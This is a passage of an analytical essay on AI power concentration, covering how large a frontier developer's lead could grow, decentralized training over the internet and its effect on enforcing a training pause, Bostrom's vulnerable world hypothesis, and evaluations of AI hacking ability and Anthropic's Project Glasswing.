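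The anti-copying scheme is at an even earlier stage. Secret sharing and multiparty computation are well-established cryptography, but using them to protect the control policy of an advanced AI is new, and Goertzel wrote in June that he had just started on the mathematics. The scheme also assumes that Hyperon can find a way of thinking that depends on many machines and is almost as good as the best alternative. If the best way of thinking fits in one data center, the network will have to give up some capability to be harder to steal, and a rival that doesn't care about theft can pull ahead.

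## How far ahead could the leader get?

Much of the disagreement over who should steer depends on how far ahead the leading developer could get. If rivals stay a few months apart and those months never matter much, no developer can dominate the others, and a national project would be less dangerous because foreign rivals could still resist it. If a short lead can suddenly become an enormous one, whoever is in front at that moment could gain power over everyone else.

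### How a lead in time becomes a lead in capability

Suppose two companies make exactly the same progress, but one is always four months behind the other. If capability doubles every D months, the leader is 2^(4/D) times as capable as its rival:

| Time for capability to double | Doublings in four months | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| One year | One-third | 1.26 times |
| One month | 4 | 16 times |
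| One week | About 17 | Over 100,000 times |

These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. "Capability" could mean the number of equally good AI workers that each company can run on its chips. The second company is four months behind in every row, but a leader with 1.26 times as many workers is slightly better off, while one with 100,000 times as many might be impossible to resist.

The last row is the least realistic because weekly doublings would have to continue for four months. Suppose instead that progress stops after ten doublings, at about 1,000 times the starting level. The leader gets there in ten weeks, while its rival only reaches the starting level in about week 17. The leader is at least 1,000 times ahead for about seven weeks, and then the gap shrinks until the rival catches up around week 27. A leader that needed a year to build robots and factories would lose its advantage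 before it could use it, but one that could sabotage its rivals by hacking might need only a few days.

The gap in months can change too. Rivals catch up by hiring the leader's researchers, stealing its weights or training their own models on its models' answers. If the leader stopped selling its best models, rivals would have no answers from them to train on. If its AI was also doing most of its research, its lead might grow when measured in months as well as in capability.

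### How close the developers are now

So far, no company has kept a large lead for long. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. Epoch AI presented the GPT-4 finding in July, so the count runs to about mid-2026.

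But the lead often passed from one OpenAI model to another, as it did in seven of the twelve changes in Epoch AI's table of record-setting models since September 2024. By the release dates in that table, OpenAI led for all but about six weeks of the 21 months up to June 2026. Google took the lead twice and lost it within a month each time. Anthropic then moved ahead with Claude Fable 5.

This makes the race look less open than the 17 changes do, though some of the margins were tiny. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 and the OpenAI model it overtook scored 161.7, each with an uncertainty of about three points either way. There is good evidence that several companies are close together, but it doesn't show that they take turns leading. Naam can fairly cite it to support his view that language models aren't a natural monopoly.

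#### Open models

The gap between closed and open models matters to people who want the public to have AI nearly as good as the companies' own. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted that the gap had widened slightly from about three months in October 2025.

The four-month figure may understate the gap between open and closed models. The average difference was 8 points on the index, which is nearly seven months of progress at the 14 points a year the frontier has been gaining. The two figures differ because the first measures how long ago a closed model reached the open model's score, and the second measures how far ahead the best closed model is now.

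*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) illustrates this with a different index. In June the open model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. For someone defending against an attacker with the best closed model, the nine-point gap matters more than the 3.4-month lag.

#### Hacking

A single score can also hide differences between skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can hack computer systems. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts leading open models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

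On AISI's 70 short tasks, which ranged from beginner to expert level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had it attack a simulated company network, in 32 steps that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the simulation result weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations, and because a model could stall if it can't plan that far ahead, even if it can hack.

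The narrower gap may not last. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has recorded. The open models it tested hadn't matched them, and AISI warns that its results don't predict whether later ones will. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, reported a larger gap on 16 October, with the best open models 6 to 7 months behind in hacking. The two organizations use different tests, so the gap hasn't necessarily widened since July. Open models were also about seven months behind in a September test of visual reasoning that used photographs of half-built furniture.

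#### China

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3 on the index, a level OpenAI had first passed a little over four months earlier.

Those three months affect the case for an American national project, because a seven-month lead would cover the six-month safety pause in Davidson and Hadshar's example without a merger.

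### Models that outsiders can't test

All these comparisons depend on models that outsiders can use. One edition of Epoch's data lists an "AI co-mathematician" from Google DeepMind as unreleased and gives it no score. Companies may have many other internal models that don't appear on any list.

In April 2026, the index made Anthropic look much further behind OpenAI than it was. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 late that month, while the best model from any other company scored 155.9, a gap of about five months at 14 points a year. But Anthropic had already announced Claude Mythos Preview, which selected partners were using to find and fix software flaws before its public release. That model isn't among the April models in Epoch's table. Anthropic took first place on the index with another model less than seven weeks after GPT-5.5 Pro came out.

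Secrecy can also make a leader's advantage look smaller than it is. Suppose a leading company uses each new model internally for three months before selling it, while a rival publishes its models as soon as they are ready. If the leader's public models appear four months ahead, its real lead is seven months. A company that stopped releasing models altogether would seem to fall behind even if its lead were growing.

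Cotra proposes requiring companies to let anyone buy any model they use internally, with an outside body checking that they comply. Rivals and governments could then see how capable the best models were and use them too. But her rule would conflict with Amodei's proposal to let the government block the release of a dangerous model. Unless a block also stopped the company from using the model itself, the company would have the exclusive access that Cotra wants to prevent.

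### Has AI begun to speed up AI research?

Rivals are likely to stay close as long as AI keeps improving at its present rate. The danger of a sudden large lead comes mainly from AI taking over AI research, as I. J. Good predicted.

AI progress has already sped up once. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterward. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through problems step by step before answering, and with heavier use of training by trial and error. Human researchers could have caused this speedup without much help from AI.

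Since September 2024 the frontier has risen in a nearly straight line, at the 14 points a year mentioned above. Companies came to use AI for much more of their own work during this period, but the rate has not visibly changed. If the easier improvements were running out, though, that rate might have been harder to maintain without AI's help. The index measures only released models, so a recent acceleration inside a company might not show up yet.

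Anthropic, which tracks how much of its research Claude leads, said in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of development. That is more cautious than Amodei's statement the same month that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer. Both could be right if the pace had risen by, say, half. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, since it benefits if people believe the AI it sells for research works, but it faces regulation and may not want to report that progress is out of control.

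There is also some evidence that AI still lacks an important research skill, the ability to learn from its mistakes. In July 2026 Epoch AI introduced EBR-bench, which tests for this by having models play a complicated board game repeatedly. The models showed little sign of learning this way. Researchers spend much of their time learning from failed experiments, so a system that can't do this would struggle to replace them. Newer models may do better, and a developer could find another way to give them this ability.

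Current evidence therefore suggests that an intelligence explosion is not already under way. It is a much weaker guide to whether one could start in a year or two, because AI's effect on the pace of AI research might stay small while people still do essential parts of the work, then grow quickly once they don't. By the time public data showed a sharp rise, the leader might already be too far ahead for new rules to restrain it.

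### Forethought's model of a software explosion

*Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three kinds of feedback that could drive such an explosion. AI could improve its own software, design better chips, or automate the factories and supply chains that make them. An explosion in software alone would probably concentrate power in one country or company, because a developer could carry it out using its existing data centers. An explosion that also depended on chipmaking would involve many companies and countries, so more of them would have bargaining power.

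Davidson has also built a model of the software explosion for Forethought. It begins when AI can do all the research needed to improve AI software, and it holds the number of chips fixed. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the software further. The model has three main inputs:

- how much faster software improves when AI first takes over the research
- how much improvement each further increase in research effort produces
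- how far software can improve before it reaches a limit.

The second input, r, determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, but the next improvement is also harder to find. Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is more than 1, because the extra researchers outweigh the growing difficulty, and more time if r is less than 1.

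Suppose the first doubling takes eight weeks. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before:

8 + 5.7 + 4 + 2.8 + 2 = 22.5 weeks.

Software is then 32 times as efficient in about five months. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before:

8 + 16 + 32 + 64 + 128 = 248 weeks.

The same improvement takes nearly five years. A rival four months behind would be in serious trouble in the first case but could keep up fairly easily in the second.

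Nobody knows the value of r for future AI research. Davidson therefore ran the model many times, each time drawing the inputs at random from ranges he considered plausible. He estimated about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. Both figures assume that AI has already become able to do all the research.

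Epoch's index gives a rough idea of what this would mean for a four-month lead. The index now rises 14 points a year, so a four-month lead is about 5 points. If three years of progress took place at an even rate within one year, the same lead would be 14 points, slightly more than the difference between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5. With ten years of progress in one year, it would be about 47 points, compared with the 36-point rise from the original GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.

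The model makes its assumptions clear, but its probabilities are only as reliable as the guesses behind them. To estimate the limits of software, Davidson asked people how AI might become more efficient than the human brain, and by how much. He calls these estimates especially speculative. Critics of the model wanted a much wider range, which would make the most dramatic explosions more likely. A wider range could also include lower limits, and an explosion that ran out of improvements early would give the leader a smaller, briefer advantage.

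### Would a shortage of chips slow it down?

Critics of the software explosion argue that AI research needs chips for experiments as well as ideas. Hiring a million more researchers wouldn't help much if they all had to wait to use the same data center.

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks. People spend four of them thinking and writing code, and computers spend the other six running experiments. If AI did the human part instantly, the project would still take six weeks, so research would be about 1.7 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would also have to cut the experiments from six weeks to one.

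Supporters of the model reply that it might manage this. Better researchers can choose more useful experiments, abandon failures sooner and test ideas on small models first. More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. These are good reasons to doubt that the six weeks are fixed. But some ideas work on small models and fail on large ones, so developers may still need tests on large models before they can trust a result.

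A company's AI researchers, experiments and customers also compete for the same chips. *The Epoch Brief* describes an analysis by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, who find that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the computing capacity to supply it. A company could turn away customers and use the freed chips for research, but it would lose revenue and might alert its rivals and government.

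A shortage of chips would slow an intelligence explosion but wouldn't necessarily keep rivals equal. If the speed of progress depends on experiments, a company with twice as many chips can run twice as many, and a clever competitor can't easily make up the difference. Leads would grow more slowly than in Davidson's model, but they might last longer, and they would go to whoever already owned the largest data centers.

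### What a large lead would be worth

A company could have far more capable AI than its rivals and still have little physical power. In an essay summarized in *The Epoch Brief*, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho criticize predictions that automated research will quickly bring technologies such as advanced nanotechnology. They argue that these predictions often consider how capable the AI will be but not how hard the technology is to build. Their objection applies less to hacking, persuasion and hidden loyalties, which don't require new factories.

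Depending on outside suppliers would also limit the leader's power, as Forethought recognizes. But the suppliers would have to use their bargaining power before the leader could replace them, and they might not know how capable its internal models had become.

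## Can frontier AI be built outside a few large data centers?

Whoever owns the largest data centers can train the biggest models and run the most experiments. Inspectors could also check those data centers if governments ever agree to limit training. If people could train a frontier model on computers scattered across the internet, a decentralized network might compete with the big companies, but a pause in training would be much harder to enforce.

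### Who has the computing power

In November 2026 the largest AI data center is probably the one Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its capacity at about 1,037 megawatts, more than the roughly 800 that the city of San Diego draws on average. Elon Musk's Colossus 2 follows at 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. About one in five of the ranking's estimates is probably off by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The growth is clearer. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

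Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital investments in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is nearly three times the level of two years ago (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) shows the strain on even the richest companies, reporting that Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year.

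Those four companies and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. They rent much of it out, so the share that AI developers use is smaller. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the total at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half.

The supply chain for the chips is even narrower. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply nearly all the fast memory. A decentralized network could spread ownership of the chips among many people, but it would still depend on these companies to supply them.

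### How training over the internet works

To train a large model, a developer divides the data among thousands of chips. Each chip works out how the model's weights should change to fit its share, and the chips combine their changes before the next step. In a data center they do this several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. Home and office internet connections are far too slow to combine changes that often.

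Take a model with 72 billion weights, each stored in two bytes. One full set of changes is

72 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes = 144 GB, or 1,152 gigabits.

At one gigabit per second, a machine needs about 19 minutes (1,152 seconds) to send it. If each step takes ten seconds of computing, the machine spends 99% of its time waiting for the connection.

One solution is to communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, each machine independently trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The machines then share their total changes since the last exchange, average them and continue from the same updated model. They can take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

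The machines can also send rougher numbers. With four bits for each weight instead of sixteen, the update is

72 × 10⁹ × 0.5 bytes = 36 GB, or 288 gigabits,

which takes 4.8 minutes to send. Five hundred ten-second steps take 83 minutes, so communication now uses only about 5% of the time. The two changes together cut the traffic by a factor of 2,000.

This is still too much for most homes. Epoch AI gives 60 megabits per second as a typical consumer upload speed. At that speed, the same update would take 80 minutes. Each machine must also download what the others have learned.

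A third trick is to send only the largest changes. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each participant divided the weights into blocks of up to 4,096 and sent just the 64 largest changes from each block. It saved the rest and added them to later updates, so small changes could build up until they were large enough to send. This shrank an update for the whole model to about 2 GB. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then exchanged updates in 70 seconds.

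These methods become less efficient as the number of machines grows. Each copy of the model learns separately for a while, so the copies diverge, and averaging them loses some of what they learned. Epoch AI reports that going from one group of machines to eight wastes about a third of the computing power. If that pattern continued, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much computation as a single data center to get the same result.

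The AI company Pluralis Research divides the model itself instead. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company cut a model into seven stages and gave each machine just one. Each machine does its part of the calculation, compresses the result about a hundredfold and sends it to a machine that holds the next stage. Gaming graphics cards can take part because none of them has to hold the whole model. Pluralis also wants to stop participants from extracting the full weights, so that the participants can own the model together and charge for its use. Goertzel hopes to protect Hyperon's control policy in a similar way.

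### The largest runs so far

A common rule of thumb says that training takes about six operations per weight for each token, a token being a word or piece of a word. Covenant-72B has 72 billion weights and learned from 1.1 trillion tokens, so its training took about

6 × 72 × 10⁹ × 1.1 × 10¹² ≈ 5 × 10²³ operations.

The same rule gives the other figures in this table:

| Model and developer | Weights | Tokens | Operations | Participants |
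|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 approved machines at once, with 112 H100s |
| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | Approved participants only |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | At least 70 in total, about 24 at a time |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research, July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3 × 10²² | 330 machines over 40 days |

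Covenant-72B is by far the best of the first three. Lidin and colleagues tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects on which guessing would score 25%. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% and an early version of Consilience 24.2%, no better than chance. Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, slightly ahead of the 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centers on nearly twice as much text. Llama 2 did better on some other tests, including two of common-sense reasoning.

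This is good evidence that strangers can train a competent model over the internet. But Llama 2 came out in July 2023, so the best internet-trained model had caught up with a model that was almost three years old. The comparison also isn't controlled, because Covenant AI used newer data and methods that would have helped in a data center too.

Another problem is that some strangers who take part may cheat or try to sabotage the model. Covenant AI paid people for useful work, so it had to check whether their work was useful. Software called Gauntlet tested a sample of the updates to see whether each improved the model, and penalized participants who seemed to be copying others instead of training on their own data. On average, about 24 participants submitted updates in each round, and the system used updates from about 17 of them.

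#### How decentralized were they?

Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, could join the Covenant-72B run. The participants exchanged their updates through storage owned by a single company, Cloudflare, which had no vote on the training but could have interrupted the run by closing the accounts.

Pluralis-8B came closer to the popular idea of a network of home computers. Most of its machines had consumer graphics cards, and the run kept going while machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. It was 63% as efficient as a data center with H100s. Pluralis didn't own the machines, but it kept some control over them. A single gatekeeper program controlled which machines could join, and the company's own servers monitored the run and saved its progress.

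The run was also very small. At the speed those 330 machines reached, they would need about 360 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) presents such projects as a third competitor alongside the United States and China and says that Pluralis used "thousands" of graphics processors. Pluralis reports 330 contributing machines, and neither its model nor Covenant-72B is close to the frontier.

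### "Decentralized" models from ordinary data centers

Some models from decentralized-AI companies owe much or all of their ability to conventional training. Prime Intellect used more than 800 scattered machines for INTELLECT-2, but only to improve QwQ-32B, a model that Alibaba had already trained. For INTELLECT-3, a later and larger project, it used centralized training. Even the chat version of Covenant-72B got its final training outside the network.

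In a March 2026 press release, 0G Labs (2026) claimed that it had already beaten Covenant-72B's record eight months earlier with DiLoCoX-107B, a model of 107 billion weights. The company says it used ordinary connections of one gigabit per second. But a training run over slow connections isn't decentralized if one organization owns all the machines, and the number of weights is a poor measure of how much training a model received. 0G Labs has started training the model again and promises to publish the weights and test results this time. Covenant AI has already published its weights, so outsiders can check its claims.

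Openness can also exist without decentralization. In September 2026 the Marin project began training a model with 535 billion weights in public, sharing its code, experiments and training logs. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) says the computing power came from one donor, the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife. Only 23 billion of the weights are active for any one token, so training on the planned 18 trillion tokens would take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times as many as Covenant-72B used.

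The largest companies are developing distributed training because it's hard to get several gigawatts of electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen large sites connected by fast private cables. One company could run all the sites without sharing control with anyone else.

### Could a network catch up?

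In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. It doesn't think slow connections are the main obstacle. Developers haven't yet combined all the known ways to reduce traffic, and Epoch AI thinks much larger runs are technically possible. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* goes further, saying there is "no core technical blocker", though Pluralis has a commercial interest in that being true.

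A decentralized network also needs enough chips. The computation used in the largest training runs over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and Epoch AI calculates that it would close in about five and a half years. But the early internet runs were so small that rapid growth was easy. No published internet run appears to have used more computation than Covenant-72B since March 2026, and sustaining the 20-fold rate would require a run of about 10²⁵ operations by March 2027.

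Epoch AI looks at two earlier networks to judge how large a decentralized AI training network could get. Folding@home, in which volunteers' computers simulated proteins for medical research, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. A network that fast could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4. The Bitcoin network has equipment worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI could support a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, which would have been at the frontier in late 2025.

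The Bitcoin comparison is generous to decentralized AI, because Bitcoin miners earn bitcoins for their work, while an AI network would have to pay its participants from sales of a model or a token that might prove worthless. Thirty billion dollars is also only about two weeks of the four big companies' spending in 2026. Bitcoin mining moved long ago from home computers to warehouses full of specialized machines, so an AI network that grew this large might no longer have many small owners.

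The five largest owners held 71% of AI computing power in late 2025, which left the equivalent of about 4.5 million H100s in other hands, by Epoch AI's figures. The largest data center had about 300,000, so a network that attracted a tenth of the remaining chips would have had more computing power than any single site. But the owners of those chips would have to agree to lend or rent them, and owners with paying customers have little reason to join an experiment. Microsoft's finance chief said in October that demand for its computing power still exceeded supply.

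Epoch AI concludes that decentralized projects probably won't reach the frontier this decade, though they may not trail far behind it. That seems right for language models. Goertzel claims that Hyperon needs only ordinary hardware. If that were true, it could be built without large data centers, but the results from training models over the internet don't support his claim, because those runs train the same kind of model as the big companies do.

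### Running a model is much easier than training one

Once a model is trained, people can run copies of it on separate computers that aren't connected to each other. At four bits per weight, Covenant-72B takes up 36 GB, so it fits on a desktop computer with two good graphics cards. People already use open-weight models this way. A network could therefore offer AI services on many independently owned machines today, but it would usually depend on a company such as DeepSeek to train the models and keep publishing them.

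Training a model has begun to look more like running one. Developers now improve models by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the successful attempts. Most of the computation goes into producing those attempts, and scattered machines can do that separately. In INTELLECT-2, the machines that produced attempts used four times as much computing power as the ones that updated the model. They could also keep working with a version that was a few updates old, so slow connections delayed them less. If this kind of training becomes a larger part of making a frontier model, decentralized networks will be able to do more of the work.

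Large data centers would still have an advantage, since a hobbyist might run a few copies of an excellent model while a company with millions of chips could run vastly more.

### What this means for a pause

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls centralized computing an attractive lever for governing AI because inspectors can find large data centers fairly easily and few organizations own them. Epoch AI finds many of these sites using satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and it can estimate a site's power from the visible cooling equipment. A government could also check electricity records and visit the sites.

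Knowing where a data center is doesn't reveal what it's used for, though. It might be training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, so enforcing a pause would also require access to the site or its chips. Sites under 100 megawatts are also harder to find. If an H100 and its share of the server need about 1.4 kilowatts, 100 megawatts can power roughly 70,000 of them. At the speed that Davidson and colleagues assume for an H100, these could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks. A determined cheat might already be able to hide a large training run in one building, without training over the internet.

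Training over the internet would make enforcement harder still because, as Epoch AI points out, it limits which models regulators can control by watching large data centers. Covenant-72B used only about a twentieth of the computation at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so current networks fall well below the legal thresholds. But a network the size of Folding@home could pass the EU's threshold in less than two months, and one with Bitcoin's resources could exceed the 10²⁷ operations that Forethought's draft treaty would allow without permission.

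As algorithms improve, governments would also have to keep lowering a limit, which would bring it closer to what networks can do. The computation needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold each year, or about 81-fold in four years. Keeping models below the level that 10²⁶ operations can reach today would then require a limit of about 10²⁴. That is less than three times what Covenant-72B used, so a permanent limit could eventually fail even if networks hardly grew.

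Goertzel thinks governments should accept losing this chokepoint. Without large data centers to watch, he writes, only an "extreme global fascist regime" could enforce a pause, if anybody could. People who share his distrust of governments can add that whoever can stop everyone's training can also exempt their friends. On this view, losing the chokepoint is a benefit because nobody could use it to create a monopoly.

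Supporters of a pause argue that if alignment turns out to be hard, the world may need to stop AI development for a year or two. That is at least conceivable while training depends on large data centers. In their view, spreading the ability to train dangerous models would remove the option for everyone, including people who never agreed to give it up.

The pause's supporters have the stronger argument for the next few years, because a decentralized network will probably be able to break a treaty's limit on AI models before it can weaken a monopoly. It has to come close to the frontier to weaken a monopoly, but a cautious treaty could set its limit far below the frontier. A network 100 times behind the leading company would do little to restrain that company, but it could still train models that the treaty had banned.

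If a pause stopped companies from scaling up while networks kept growing 20-fold a year, the 1,000-fold gap would close in about 2.3 years instead of five and a half. Goertzel could welcome that as the network ending the companies' control of AI. Someone who wanted the time for safety research would have to extend the pause to networks or expect it to stop working once they caught up.

Stopping a network might be easier than its supporters suggest, at least at first. A project that recruits strangers can't stay secret, and Covenant AI recorded its participants on a public blockchain. A government that wanted to end the run could have started with Cloudflare or the owners of the expensive B200s. Rules built into new industrial chips, like the weekly permits Buterin proposes, could also restrict machines outside the big data centers, but not the gaming cards people already own. A few hundred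 of those cards aren't enough to train a dangerous model, but tens of millions might be, if anyone could persuade their owners to take part.

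## Does spreading powerful AI help attackers or defenders?

A decentralized network that can train banned models is dangerous only if people can do something terrible with those models. Naam and Buterin think spreading AI widely can help people defend themselves, while supporters of a pause worry more about what attackers would do with it. The evidence so far suggests that the answer differs between computer security and biology.

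### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom made the best-known case for strict control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (helpful) or gray (somewhat harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one through luck, and he points out that inventions can't be undone. A commenter applied the same image to competing AGI projects.

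An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough. Physicists couldn't have kept the secret for long, because others would have worked it out too, and no government could have confiscated all the glass and metal. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

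Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, countries can't reliably solve the problems they share, and a few people would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade.

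Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon, whatever the punishment. If everyone had access to it, that would mean at least

8 × 10⁹ ÷ 10⁶ = 8,000 attackers.

If only 10,000 people had access, there would be about a 1% chance that any of them was an attacker. This is the basic case for restricting access. But the harm also depends on how many attacks succeed and how bad each one is. Defenses that stopped 99.9% of 8,000 attacks would still let eight through, and the world might not recover if those eight were engineered pandemics rather than database thefts.

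Bostrom considers two general remedies. One is policing good enough to catch almost anyone who starts preparing mass murder. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI watches the recordings, and officers step in when it detects something suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP. The other remedy is global governance strong enough to make every state take part and to stop states from attacking one another.

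He claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it's true. He also suggests milder measures for biology, such as background checks in some laboratories. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so nobody else would need to own the machines.

### The danger of the remedy

Bostrom accepts that total surveillance and a world government could themselves cause a catastrophe, but his paper deliberately leaves most of their drawbacks aside. He warns that surveillance could help despots survive rebellions, and that a world government would be a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, people might never get to try a better system.

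His surveillance system would also be very useful for an AI-enabled coup, because AI would do most of the watching and few officers would be able to refuse.

Naam makes the same objection to controls on AI, calling the proposed solutions a "risk factor for totalitarianism". In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom fears, and warns against relying too much on governance.

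These objections are strongest while the black ball is hypothetical, because people would be giving up freedom to prevent a disaster that might never happen. But Bostrom notes that in some cases the controls would have to exist before the invention, so waiting for proof could be fatal. The objections also have less force against narrow controls. A government that screens orders for dangerous DNA gains far less power over its citizens than one that records their conversations.

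### What AI can do for hackers

Naam expects defenders to win in computer security eventually, but he thinks intrusions will get worse first because attackers adapt faster. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, gave some idea of how much worse they could get.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. In the simulated attack on a company network that AISI later used to test open models, Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

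A newer version did so in six of ten attempts. In three of ten attempts, it also completed a simulated attack on industrial equipment that the first version had failed (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

The trend was accelerating too. In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, which would multiply it by about 2.8 in a year. By February 2026, the estimated doubling time was 4.7 months, which would multiply it by nearly six. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend, though this may have been a one-time jump.

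The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones. They had no security staff defending them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access to the network. That is still worrying, because many small businesses and local governments have such systems.

### Giving defenders a head start

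In April, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to about 50 organizations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers got a model as good. This program, Project Glasswing, is the largest test so far of staged access, in which a developer lets defenders use a model before everyone else.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found over 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. By the end of July, the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That figure comes from Anthropic's own survey of some of its partners and doesn't show how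 many of the flaws they fixed.

#### Too many flaws to fix

Progress was much slower in open-source software, which much of the internet depends on and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May it had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. Including less serious flaws, 97 of the 1,596 it reported had been fixed, according to figures quoted by Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

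Anthropic explained that most of the reports were recent, that it was probably missing some fixes, and that maintainers were overloaded, with some asking it to slow down. The first explanation no longer applies to the reports from last spring. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that between early September and 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes, bringing the totals to 37,966 findings and 217 fixes.

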